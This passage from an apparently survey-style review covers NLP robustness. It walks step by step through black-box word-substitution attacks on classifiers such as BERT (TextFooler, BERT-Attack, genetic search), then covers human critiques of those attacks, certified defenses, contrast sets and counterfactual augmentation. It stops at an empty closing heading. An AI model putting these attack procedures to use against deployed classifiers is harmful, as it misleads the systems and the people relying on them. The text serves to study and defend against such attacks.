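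Correcting misspelled text before a model processes it remains unreliable. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a spell checker recovered 30 percent of the accuracy lost to keyboard typos on a reading task but lowered accuracy further on swapped letters. When the model corrected the text itself, its accuracy on the same task fell from 73 to 13 percent because it rewrote parts of the passage that it needed to answer the questions.

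## Word substitutions: attacks, doubts about them and guarantees

Replacing a word with a synonym also tests for oversensitivity, and it leaves no misspelling for a spell checker to find. But few synonyms are exact. "Film", "movie", "picture" and "footage" all differ slightly in meaning, whereas a reader can easily tell that "flim" should be "film". Critics therefore doubt that the recorded answers are still correct for texts altered by the best-known attacks.

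These attacks are constrained searches. Given a text X that the model F classifies correctly, the attacker looks for an altered text X′ such that

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim measures similarity in meaning and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. The attacker also tries to change as few words as possible. Unlike HotFlip, the attacks described here do not use the model's gradients. They only submit texts and read the model's answers and confidence scores.

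### From genetic search to BERT-Attack

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most promising ones. To alter a text, the algorithm picks a word at random and finds its eight nearest neighbors among word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. These vectors place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. The algorithm uses a language model to discard the neighbors that fit the context worst, then substitutes the one that most raises the attacked model's confidence in the wrong label.

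The attack changed the predicted label of 97 percent of IMDb film reviews, replacing 14.7 percent of the words on average. In one negative review, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot", and after a few more swaps the classifier labeled the review positive. On SNLI, the attack succeeded for 70 percent of the hypotheses. Twenty volunteers labeled 100 altered reviews, and 92.3 percent of their answers matched the original label.

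Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced a faster attack called TextFooler. Here is how it handles the negative review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality":

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how much the model's confidence in "negative" falls. If the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.70 without "contrived", for example, that word's importance is 0.25. If a deletion changes the answer, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label. It then ranks the words and ignores function words such as "the".
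2. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 near neighbors from the same kind of word vectors. For "contrived", these include "engineered".
3. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate network to compare the sentence before and after the swap. It drops candidates that lower the similarity too much.
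5. If any remaining candidate changes the model's answer, TextFooler picks the one that best preserves the sentence's meaning by this measure, and stops. Otherwise it makes the swap that most lowers the model's confidence and goes on to the next word.

Replacing three words in this review was enough to make a recurrent network (an older type of model that processes text one word at a time) label it positive. "Contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances", and "totally" became "fully".

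*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT itself to propose the replacements. BERT suggests words that suit the context, whereas TextFooler starts from the same list of neighbors for a word in every sentence. The attack doesn't mask the original word, because BERT would then predict from the context alone, and "dog" fits after "I like the" as well as "cat" does. For sentiment tasks, it removes known antonyms from the candidates. It needed 454 queries to the target model per IMDb review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler and 6,493 for the genetic search.

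Both attacks reduced the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT models drastically. The figures are percentages, and for the two NLI datasets the attacks changed only the hypothesis:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after TextFooler | Words changed | Accuracy after BERT-Attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 10.6 | 15.4 |
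| Fake News (real or fake articles) | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 15.5 | 1.1 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 7.4 | 12.4 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 85.1 | 9.6 | 15.2 | 7.9 | 8.8 |

Much of TextFooler's effect comes from its choice of which words to change. On one-sentence film reviews, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0 to 11.5 percent. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 percent.

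### Whether the meaning survives

The attacks' designers checked their examples with people. Jin and colleagues found that human labels for the original and altered texts agreed 92 percent of the time on film reviews and 85 percent on SNLI. They also listed some bad swaps, such as replacing "kid" with "girl", which can turn an entailed hypothesis into a neutral one. Li and colleagues found that human accuracy fell from 91 to 85 percent on IMDb and from 90 to 70 percent on MultiNLI. One of their altered reviews ends with "i inordinately recommend it" instead of "i highly recommend it".

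Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argued that such checks were too lenient. Some had asked people whether two texts were "similar", and people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words matter. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They wanted an average of at least 4, but TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original. One text changed the description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", so a classifier that calls the new version negative is not obviously wrong.

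They then ran TextFooler with a grammar checker and much stricter similarity thresholds, which they had set using human judgments. The average rating for preserved meaning rose to about 4, and the attack rarely succeeded:

| Dataset | Success of original TextFooler (%) | Success with stricter constraints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| One-sentence film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 |
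| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MultiNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 |

Loose constraints also explain why TextFooler had seemed better than the genetic search. When Morris and colleagues gave both methods the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, although it needed over 40 times as many queries. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports a separate evaluation in which most attacks fooled the classifiers, but their language was often unnatural and they did not properly preserve the original label.

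*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) studied TextFooler, BERT-Attack and two similar attacks, PWWS and BAE, on news topics and Yelp reviews. For each attack, crowd workers rated 100 swaps in context on a seven-point scale for whether the meaning survived. The share rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") was 24 percent for TextFooler, 13 percent for PWWS, 7 percent for BERT-Attack and 3 percent for BAE.

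An attack usually swaps several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every swap was acceptable. Let q be the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change i words. They estimated the share of valid attacks as

Σ p(i) · qⁱ.

With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24 percent chance of being valid, and one that changes three words has a 0.24³ ≈ 1.4 percent chance. Counting all attacks, however many words they changed, the estimated share that were valid was about 4 percent for TextFooler and 1 percent for BAE. Hauser and colleagues therefore judged that 96 to 99 percent of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

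They also found a loophole in TextFooler. After each swap, it compares the new sentence with the previous version instead of the original, so the meaning can drift a little each time. Comparing with the original text at the same threshold cut the attack's success rate from about 85 to 25 percent on news topics and from about 90 to 49 percent on Yelp.

Finally, Hauser and colleagues tried two simple defenses. During training, they added copies of each text with important words randomly replaced by near neighbors. At test time, they made eight randomly altered copies of each input and added up the model's outputs. TextFooler's success rate on news topics fell to 52.4 percent with the first defense and 3.9 percent with both, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. On Yelp, the rates were 29.8 and 4.4 percent. The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack also fell below 5 percent,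 but only after Hauser and colleagues had required a minimum similarity between the original and substituted words in both attacks. That constraint alone cut BERT-Attack's success rate on news topics from 79 to 21 percent.

### What can be said in reply

A word substitution in a sentiment test can change the meaning slightly as long as the label stays correct. "Horrific acting" differs a little from "terrible acting", but both are negative. In the designers' own studies, people usually gave altered reviews the original sentiment label, even though the models did not. This argument is weaker for NLI, where small changes in meaning often change the correct label, as the drop in human accuracy to 70 percent on MultiNLI suggests.

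The figure of 96 to 99 percent is also uncertain, because it comes from multiplying ratings of single swaps rather than from judgments of whole texts. The formula assumes that good and bad swaps are spread evenly across attacks. If half of the attacks had 48 percent acceptable swaps and the other half had none, the overall share would still be 24 percent, but the share of valid three-word attacks would be 0.48³ / 2 ≈ 5.5 percent instead of 1.4. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is, if anything, too generous to the attacks, partly because readers become less willing to accept a text as its changes add up. Either way, most of these attacks probably fail their standard.

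The success rates below 5 percent have a more serious limitation. The attacker searched for swaps that fooled the model without the eight-copy vote, which was applied only afterwards. A real attacker would query the whole system and could look for swaps that survive the vote. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this but expect such an attack to remain difficult.

Some failures are clearly real. When Morris and colleagues' strict attack replaced "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", BERT's answer changed from negative to positive. Morris and colleagues' thresholds may also miss valid failures, since Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted some swaps that fall below them. BERT is much less fragile than an accuracy of 10 percent suggests, but it sometimes changes its answer for no good reason.

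### A guarantee for every combination

If an attack fails, a better search might still succeed. Training on successful attacks has given mixed results. Alzantot and colleagues saw no benefit, while Jin and colleagues only raised BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5 to 18.7 percent. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) instead presents a method for proving that no allowed combination of synonyms changes the answer. The combinations could not be checked one by one, because the median IMDb review has about 10³¹ of them.

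Their method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range that must contain the model's output for every combination. Take a toy classifier that represents each word by two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and calls a one-word review positive if 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero. The review is "good", and the list allows two substitutes:

| Word | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
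| decent | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The method keeps only the range of each number, here 0.5 to 0.8 for x₁ and 0.1 to 0.4 for x₂. In general, if the inputs lie between ℓ and u and a layer has weights a and bias b, its output lies between μ − r and μ + r, where

μ = a · (ℓ + u)/2 + b and r = |a| · (u − ℓ)/2.

In the example, μ = 2 × 0.65 − 0.25 = 1.05 and r = 2 × 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.45, so the score must lie between 0.6 and 1.5. The whole range is above zero, which proves that the classifier outputs "positive" for all three words.

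The lowest real score is 0.8, but the lower bound is 0.6 because it allows for an imaginary word with the x₁ of "fine" and the x₂ of "decent". If the classifier subtracted 0.7 from every score, all three words would still have positive scores, but the range would start at −0.1 and the proof would fail. A missing certificate therefore doesn't show that the model makes a mistake.

For a longer text, the method calculates one such set of ranges per word and passes the sets through the network layer by layer, so the computation grows with the number of words, not the number of combinations. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews.

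In an ordinary network, the ranges become so wide by the last layer that they prove almost nothing. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to reduce the upper bound on the worst-case error along with the usual error. Here are their results for a small convolutional network, which reads text through a short moving window, on IMDb:

| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
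|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| With interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The true accuracy under the worst allowed substitutions lies between the two columns. After training with interval bounds, the network is provably right on every allowed version of 74.2 percent of the reviews, but its ordinary accuracy falls from 89 to 81 percent. On SNLI, a simple model reached a certified accuracy of 72.7 percent, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 83 to 79 percent. In the same year, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the technique to both character changes and synonyms.

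### The synonym list

The proof covers only the substitutes on the list. Jia and colleagues made the list by adapting Alzantot and colleagues' method. They took up to eight near neighbors of each word among the word vectors and used a language model to rule out those that made the sentence implausible.

Some of the allowed substitutions are questionable. In an example from Jia and colleagues, "best" may become "better", which is weaker praise. Training on a bad substitution teaches the model to ignore a difference in meaning that it should respond to. The errors also add up along chains of neighbors. When Jia and colleagues grouped each word with its neighbors and their neighbors in turn, one group held 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible".

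The list also leaves out many valid changes. Almost half of the vocabulary (24,389 words) has no neighbors, so for those words the guarantee covers only the original word. The guarantee also doesn't cover inserted words, deleted words or rephrased sentences. Because a certificate only shows that the answer stays the same, it can't detect overstability.

### Voting in larger models

Interval bounds work poorly for BERT because they widen exponentially with the depth of the network until they are useless, as *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) explains. The usual alternative is randomized smoothing, which uses only the model's outputs. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) describes one version, SAFER, which makes many copies of a text with random synonym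 swaps and averages the model's outputs. If one answer leads by a wide enough margin, an attacker's swaps cannot change it.

In Bao and colleagues' tests, SAFER raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 12.4 to 88.1 percent on IMDb, and its ordinary accuracy fell by only about a point. SAFER helped less on one-sentence reviews, which have fewer words to outweigh a bad swap. Accuracy under attack rose from 16.9 to 55.4 percent, while ordinary accuracy fell from 86.2 to 79.0 percent.

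Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, extended this approach to large language models. Their program leaves s of a text's n words in place in each copy and replaces the rest with similar words. An attacker who changes d words cannot alter the result if the leading answer's share of the votes exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2γΔ, where

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n, so Δ is the chance that a copy keeps at least one of the changed words. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, allows for replacements that restore the meaning. With n = 20, s = 4 and γ = 1, Δ is 0.20 for one changed word, so the lead must exceed 40 percentage points. For two changed words, Δ is 0.37, and the lead must exceed 74 points.

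This guarantee is weaker than Jia and colleagues'. It holds only with high probability, because the program samples a limited number of copies. It also covers only a shortened text, because a language model first removes the less informative words. The formula seems to assume that a word has no influence once the program has replaced it, which is doubtful if the program chose the replacement from that word's synonyms.

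### Swaps in questions for language models

Researchers still use attacks from 2018 to 2020. *RTD-Guard* (2026) tests a defense against TextFooler, Morris and colleagues' strict version of it, PWWS and BAE, and describes word-level attacks as the main practical threat to NLP systems. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) still evaluates its defense on BERT and older networks.

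Studies of large language models often skip the search and rewrite each question once. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had Llama 3.3 replace words with synonyms in three benchmarks and tested 23 models on the rewritten versions. Average accuracy on MMLU's exam questions fell 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 points when Llama changed only the sentence structure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell 9.3 points from 80.0. On SQuAD, where the rewriting had to leave the answer in the paragraph unchanged, average F1 fell only 3.4 points.

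Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models depend heavily on surface wording, but Morris and colleagues' objection applies here too. In one published example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the rewriting changed the correct choice from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original is the established name of Maslow's theory, so a student who knew it might also hesitate over the new version. Llama was instructed to preserve technical terms but evidently did not always do so.

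The effect of model size also fits this explanation. On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy (the correlation was 0.84), which Kostić and colleagues interpret as a lack of robustness. But removing a term should not lower the accuracy of a model that never knew it. The smallest Llama model scored 25.7 percent on the original questions, about chance, and lost less than a point. On SQuAD, where the answer remained in the text, larger models tended to lose less.

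*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a model that grades students' answers. Synonym swaps reduced its reliability more than typos did, but some swaps changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the model could be right to mark the new answer wrong. *Brittlebench* (2026) raises the possibility of the opposite bias, in which a language model's paraphrase makes a question easier because it standardizes the wording or because models prefer text that a model wrote.

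## Contrast sets and counterfactual editing

Synonym attacks test whether a model changes an answer it should have kept. Testing for overstability requires edits that change the correct answer, as when Niven and Kao negated the claims in their argument test. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that dataset builders routinely make slight edits to examples from their own test set, usually so that the correct answer changes. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set.

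One contrast set comes from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The original question is whether the president lives in the White House, and the edited one is whether George Washington did. According to the paragraph, every president since John Adams has lived there, so the answer changes from yes to no.

### The local decision boundary

A classifier divides possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and its decision boundary is where these regions meet. Gardner and colleagues picture a dataset as points on a plane, with a correct boundary that winds between the two labels. If the writers' habits leave large areas of the plane empty, a straight line may separate the remaining points almost perfectly in both the training and test sets. Nobody can fill all the gaps, but an editor can add a few points close to an existing one and check whether the model's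 boundary is correct there.

Let x be the original example and d(x, x′) the distance between two inputs. The local decision boundary around x is the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

which contains every input closer to x than ε, together with its correct label y′. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this set, typically one in which y′ differs from the label of x. A model f is consistent on C(x) if f(x′) = y′ for every member, and its contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets on which it is consistent. The published scores also require the right answer to the original example.

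The definition does not specify how to measure distance between texts or how to choose the sample. Gardner and colleagues leave both to expert judgment.

### Experts and no model

The experts should ideally be the people who built the dataset, because they know which skills it is meant to test, and this is hard to convey to crowd workers. Simple rules can produce paraphrases, but Gardner and colleagues argue that a program that could reliably edit an example so that its right answer changes would usually have to know how to do the task already.

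They also advise against showing the editors a model's answers. Editors who see which changes fool a model will tend to target that model's particular weaknesses, making the resulting set less useful for testing other models. They accept trying a model on a few early edits to decide which phenomena to focus on. To avoid the same bias, they prefer to publish contrast sets with a new dataset rather than add them years later, when the failures of existing models are well known.

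For most of the ten datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Film reviews took about seven minutes each, or about 70 hours for 588 reviews. Sentences for testing a parser took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allow the required change and the editor had to redo part of the grammatical analysis.

### Results

Besides the IMDb film reviews and BoolQ, the table below covers DROP, a reading comprehension dataset whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic, and an attachment task, in which a parser decides which word a prepositional phrase belongs to. For example, in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but if it is changed to "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The scores are percentages, except that DROP's first two are F1 scores:

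| Dataset | Edited examples | Contrast sets | Score on original test | Score on edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 488 | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| DROP | 947 | 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| BoolQ | 339 | 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Prepositional attachment | 150 | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The models were at or near the best available for each task. To check whether the edited examples were harder or contained mistakes, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 originals and as many edited examples themselves for four of the ten datasets. Nobody answered examples they had written. On IMDb they scored 94.3 percent on the original reviews and 93.9 percent on the edited ones. They lost 1.2 points on a dataset about arguments and 3.0 and 6.8 points on two reading comprehension datasets. The models lost 4.6, 15.2 and 15.1 points on the same three datasets.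 Gardner and colleagues give no human scores for DROP, BoolQ or attachment, so greater difficulty could explain part of the models' drop on those datasets.

For DROP, a breakdown of 100 edits partly answers this worry. The model did best on edits that added a step of reasoning, with an F1 of 67.5, even though these should make a question harder. Its F1 was 53.2 on edits that reversed part of the meaning, such as "shortest" to "longest", and 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events. Many of the original questions about wars ask which of two events came first, and the paragraphs usually describe events in chronological order. A model can therefore do well on these questions by assuming that the event mentioned first happened first, but this can fail when an editor changes the dates.

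### What consistency adds to accuracy

When each set has one edit, consistency can't exceed accuracy on the edited examples, and it is usually lower because the model must also get the original right. How much lower depends on whether the errors fall on the same pairs. If a model is right on a share a of the originals and a share b of the edited versions, and its errors on the two are independent, its consistency is a · b. For IMDb this gives 0.938 × 0.842 ≈ 79 percent, close to the actual 77.8 percent. For attachment it gives 0.647 × 0.460 ≈ 30 percent, well above the parser's actual 17.3 percent (26 of 150 pairs).

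The parser got only the original sentence right in 47.4 percent of the pairs (64.7 − 17.3), only the edited sentence right in 28.7 percent, and neither right in 6.6 percent. It was right exactly once in 76 percent of the pairs, compared with the 51 percent that independent errors would produce. Each sentence has two plausible attachments and the edit switches which one is correct, so being right exactly once means producing the same attachment both times. The parser seems usually to attach "with" to the same word, whether "demanded" or "talks", regardless of what comes next. Gardner and colleagues describe it as "almost always unable to change its attachment", which overstates a figure of about three quarters. But the fault is serious, and ordinary tests had not revealed it. A parser of the same design scores 95.7 percent on a standard collection of English sentences.

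This calculation assumes that the score on the original test also holds for the examples that the editors chose. It does for attachment, because the 64.7 percent comes from the unedited versions of the same sentences. For IMDb it cannot hold exactly. With error rates of 6.2 and 15.8 percent on the same pairs, at most 22 percent of the pairs could contain an error, so consistency would be at least 78.0 percent, which is slightly above the reported figure. Consistency can vary only within a narrow range when both accuracies are high. For IMDb that range was about 78 to 84 percent, so the consistency score adds little information to the two accuracies.

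Comparing consistency between datasets is also risky. BoolQ's contrast sets have almost five edits each on average. If every set had that size and errors were independent, about 17 percent of the sets would be entirely correct, but the actual figure is 59.0 percent. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain sets, perhaps because some paragraphs are hard to understand or because several edits of one question test the same point.

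### The same edits as training data

A few months before contrast sets appeared, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers make similar edits to create training data. They gave each of 2,500 IMDb reviews to two workers, who had to reverse its sentiment, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some workers changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic" or put scare quotes around words of praise. For NLI, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis of 2,500 SNLI pairs to fit each of the other two labels, and a different group checked the results. Workers spent four to five minutes on each edit and earned 65 cents for it.

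Counterfactual editing is meant to break the link between the label and words that do not determine it. Suppose "horror" occurs in 100 reviews, of which 70 are negative. Editors reverse the sentiment of each review but leave the genre unchanged, which adds 70 positive and 30 negative reviews containing "horror". The combined data then has 100 of each, so the word no longer predicts sentiment.

Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on original reviews, edited reviews or both, and tested them on new reviews of each kind. The linear classifier here considers only which words occur, and the figures are percentages:

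| Training reviews | Linear, tested on originals | Linear, tested on edited | BERT, tested on originals | BERT, tested on edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear classifier trained on originals was no better than guessing on edited reviews, and the one trained on edited reviews did nearly as badly on originals. Training on both fixed this, though the classifier scored one or two points lower on originals than one trained on the same number of reviews, all originals. BERT was affected much less even when trained on only one set, presumably because it had learned more in pretraining about which words express an opinion.

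BERT did worse on NLI. After training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, it scored 77.8 percent on ordinary test pairs but only 44.6 percent on pairs with an edited premise. Training on a set of the same size that included edited pairs raised accuracy on the edited-premise pairs to 64.6 percent but lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs to 73.5 percent. A hypothesis-only model trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0 percent on ordinary pairs but 15.4 percent on pairs with an edited premise, far worse than guessing, because the hypothesis in those pairs still contains clues to its old label, which is now always wrong.

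These results leave open whether the models learned the task better or just what edited text looks like. BERT could tell original reviews from edited ones 77 percent of the time, so the edits have a recognizable style. Tests on other kinds of text are therefore better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues tested five classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and in 14 of the 15 comparisons, training on the combined data gave higher accuracy than training on an equal number of original reviews. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0 to 85.1 percent on Amazon reviews and from 79.3 to 82.9 percent on tweets.

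Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, looked for the cause. They reasoned that if people can identify the words that determine sentiment, replacing those words with random ones in the training data should hurt a classifier everywhere, while replacing the other words should hurt it only on text from the same source. When they replaced the identified words, a linear classifier lost about 11 points on IMDb and 29 on Yelp. When they replaced the other words, it lost about 10 points on IMDb but gained 1.5 on Yelp. In NLI, contrary to the prediction, replacing the other words also lowered accuracy on other datasets, by 2.3 to 5.5 points, though replacing the identified words lowered it far more.

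### The case against training on edits

A fair test of edited data compares it with an equal amount of new, ordinary data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) did this for NLI in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on 8,300 original and edited SNLI pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on only the 1,700 originals behind the edits, and tested each model on MultiNLI. The model trained on originals and edits did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on ordinary pairs.

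On the stress test that adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, the model trained with edits did worse than both other models. Huang and colleagues suspect that the editors often used negation to create contradictions, which would have strengthened the existing association between negation and the contradiction label. They also found fewer distinct four-word sequences in the training set with edits (42,500) than in the ordinary one (60,200), because an edited sentence repeats most of its original.

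Edits might still be worth buying if they are cheaper than new examples. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied this trade-off on BoolQ in *More Bang for Your Buck*. If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r, a group of one new question and c − 1 edits costs 1 + (c − 1)r. When r = 1/3, a group of four costs 2 units, so a budget of 1,500 units buys 750 groups, or 3,000 questions. The same budget buys only 1,500 questions without edits.

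At about that price, which they estimated from their own costs, training with edits improved RoBERTa's score by about 10 percent on BoolQ's contrast sets and 5 percent on questions from another dataset. Edits remained worthwhile up to about 60 percent of the cost of a new question, but gave no clear advantage at equal cost. The benefit therefore depends on the price, and Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, cite a separate NLI study in which an edit cost about as much as a new example.

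Joshi and He also offer an explanation for the mixed results. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and an editor turns "The two children are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The words "two" and "children" now occur once with each label, so a simple classifier will give them no weight. The edits neutralize "horror" in film reviews in the same way. But "two" does matter, because "The three children are eating something" would also be a contradiction. The model can't distinguish relevant words that editors never change from irrelevant ones. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that if the edits cover too few of the relevant features, the model can perform worse than it would with no edits.

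They then sorted the NLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples, half of them originals and half edits of a single type. Average accuracy over five runs, in percent:

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on changed quantities | Tested on changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
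| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Training on either kind of edit improved performance on new edits of the same kind but reduced it on every other kind shown. Edits that replaced whole phrases generalized better, probably because they cover more kinds of change. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples fixed and added more types of edit, accuracy on MultiNLI rose.

More edits from the same workers did not bring the same variety. Training on edited data gave better results on MultiNLI than training on ordinary SNLI data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Adding edits raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7 to 60.2 percent, which is within the variation between runs, but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, the better pretrained model, from 73.8 to 70.0 percent. As Huang and colleagues had suspected, including the edits also made contradictions even more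 common among hypotheses with a negation.

The favorable results come mainly from sentiment and the unfavorable ones from NLI, which fits this explanation. Reviewers use a fairly small range of expressions to show whether they liked something, and editors who reverse the sentiment will change many of them. Words such as "excellent" also mean the same in a product review as in a film review. In NLI, almost any word can decide the label, so editors who make the smallest possible change leave most of the relevant words untouched. For NLI, the evidence gives no reason to prefer edited examples over the same number of new ones, except perhaps when data is very scarce.

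### Limits as a test

These objections apply to training. Huang and colleagues still recommend edited examples for testing, where similarity to the originals is an advantage, as it is in linguists' minimal pairs.

If a model fails on a contrast set, its boundary is in the wrong place near that example. Passing is much weaker evidence that the boundary is right, because the editors have tried only a few of the many possible changes. A parser that handles "with great urgency" correctly might still fail on "over lunch". Gardner and colleagues therefore treat consistency as an upper limit on how well a model matches the correct boundary. They also keep contrast sets out of the training data, since a model could learn the editors' habits as easily as it learned the original writers'.

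The editors' choices affect the score. Gardner and colleagues edited the same IMDb test reviews that crowd workers had edited for Kaushik and colleagues, and they used the same BERT setup and training data. BERT scored 88.3 percent on the crowd workers' versions and 84.2 percent on the expert versions by Gardner and colleagues. Both figures depend on which edits the editors thought of, so neither is the true accuracy near the decision boundary. Even among the crowd workers, two people who edited the same review agreed on only about a quarter of the places to change.

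### Recent contrast sets

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of questions to study practical advice. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, many language models recommend walking, overlooking that the car has to be there. But a model that answers "drive" may just prefer the more cautious option, so the researchers also ask about cases without such a requirement, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card.

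CORE-100 has 100 pairs of scenarios, one with an obstacle and one without, that often differ by only a word. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, means the object is no longer too heavy to carry. Claude helped draft the scenarios, but human raters determined the right answers, and a pair was kept only if at least four of five raters agreed on each version. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the obstacle was present, which put it first among ten models. When the obstacle was absent, it still answered as if the obstacle were there 18 percent of the time, and it ranked fourth on the average of the two accuracies. GPT-5.4 made this mistake 31 percent of the time and the raters 10 percent, although the raters' rate is biased downward because their own answers determined which pairs were kept. A prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on a larger set of obstacle questions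 did not improve results on the pairs.

For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students edit 279 difficult competition mathematics problems in two ways. One edit changed the answer but kept the solution method, and the other made that method fail. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3 percent of the originals, 95.0 percent of the versions that kept the method and 78.5 percent of those that needed a new one. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from a round table of ten, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the edited version, the three speak in a particular order and each speaker after the first must sit next to the previous one, so the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the edited problem as the original and answered 1/12.

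The drop reflects both this kind of mistake and the difficulty that the editors deliberately added to the second group of problems. In a sample of 20 of o1-mini's errors, the researchers attributed about 40 percent to applying a memorized method where it no longer worked. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far stronger at mathematics.

Content moderation needs the same kind of test, because a slur can appear in an insult or in a sentence condemning the insult. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents 163 pairs generated from templates in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Two simple classifiers had similar accuracy (82.5 and 84.7 percent) but differed more in consistency (58.9 and 71.2 percent). A leading language model got every pair right, so the set is useful mainly for comparing smaller systems.

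### Edits written by language models

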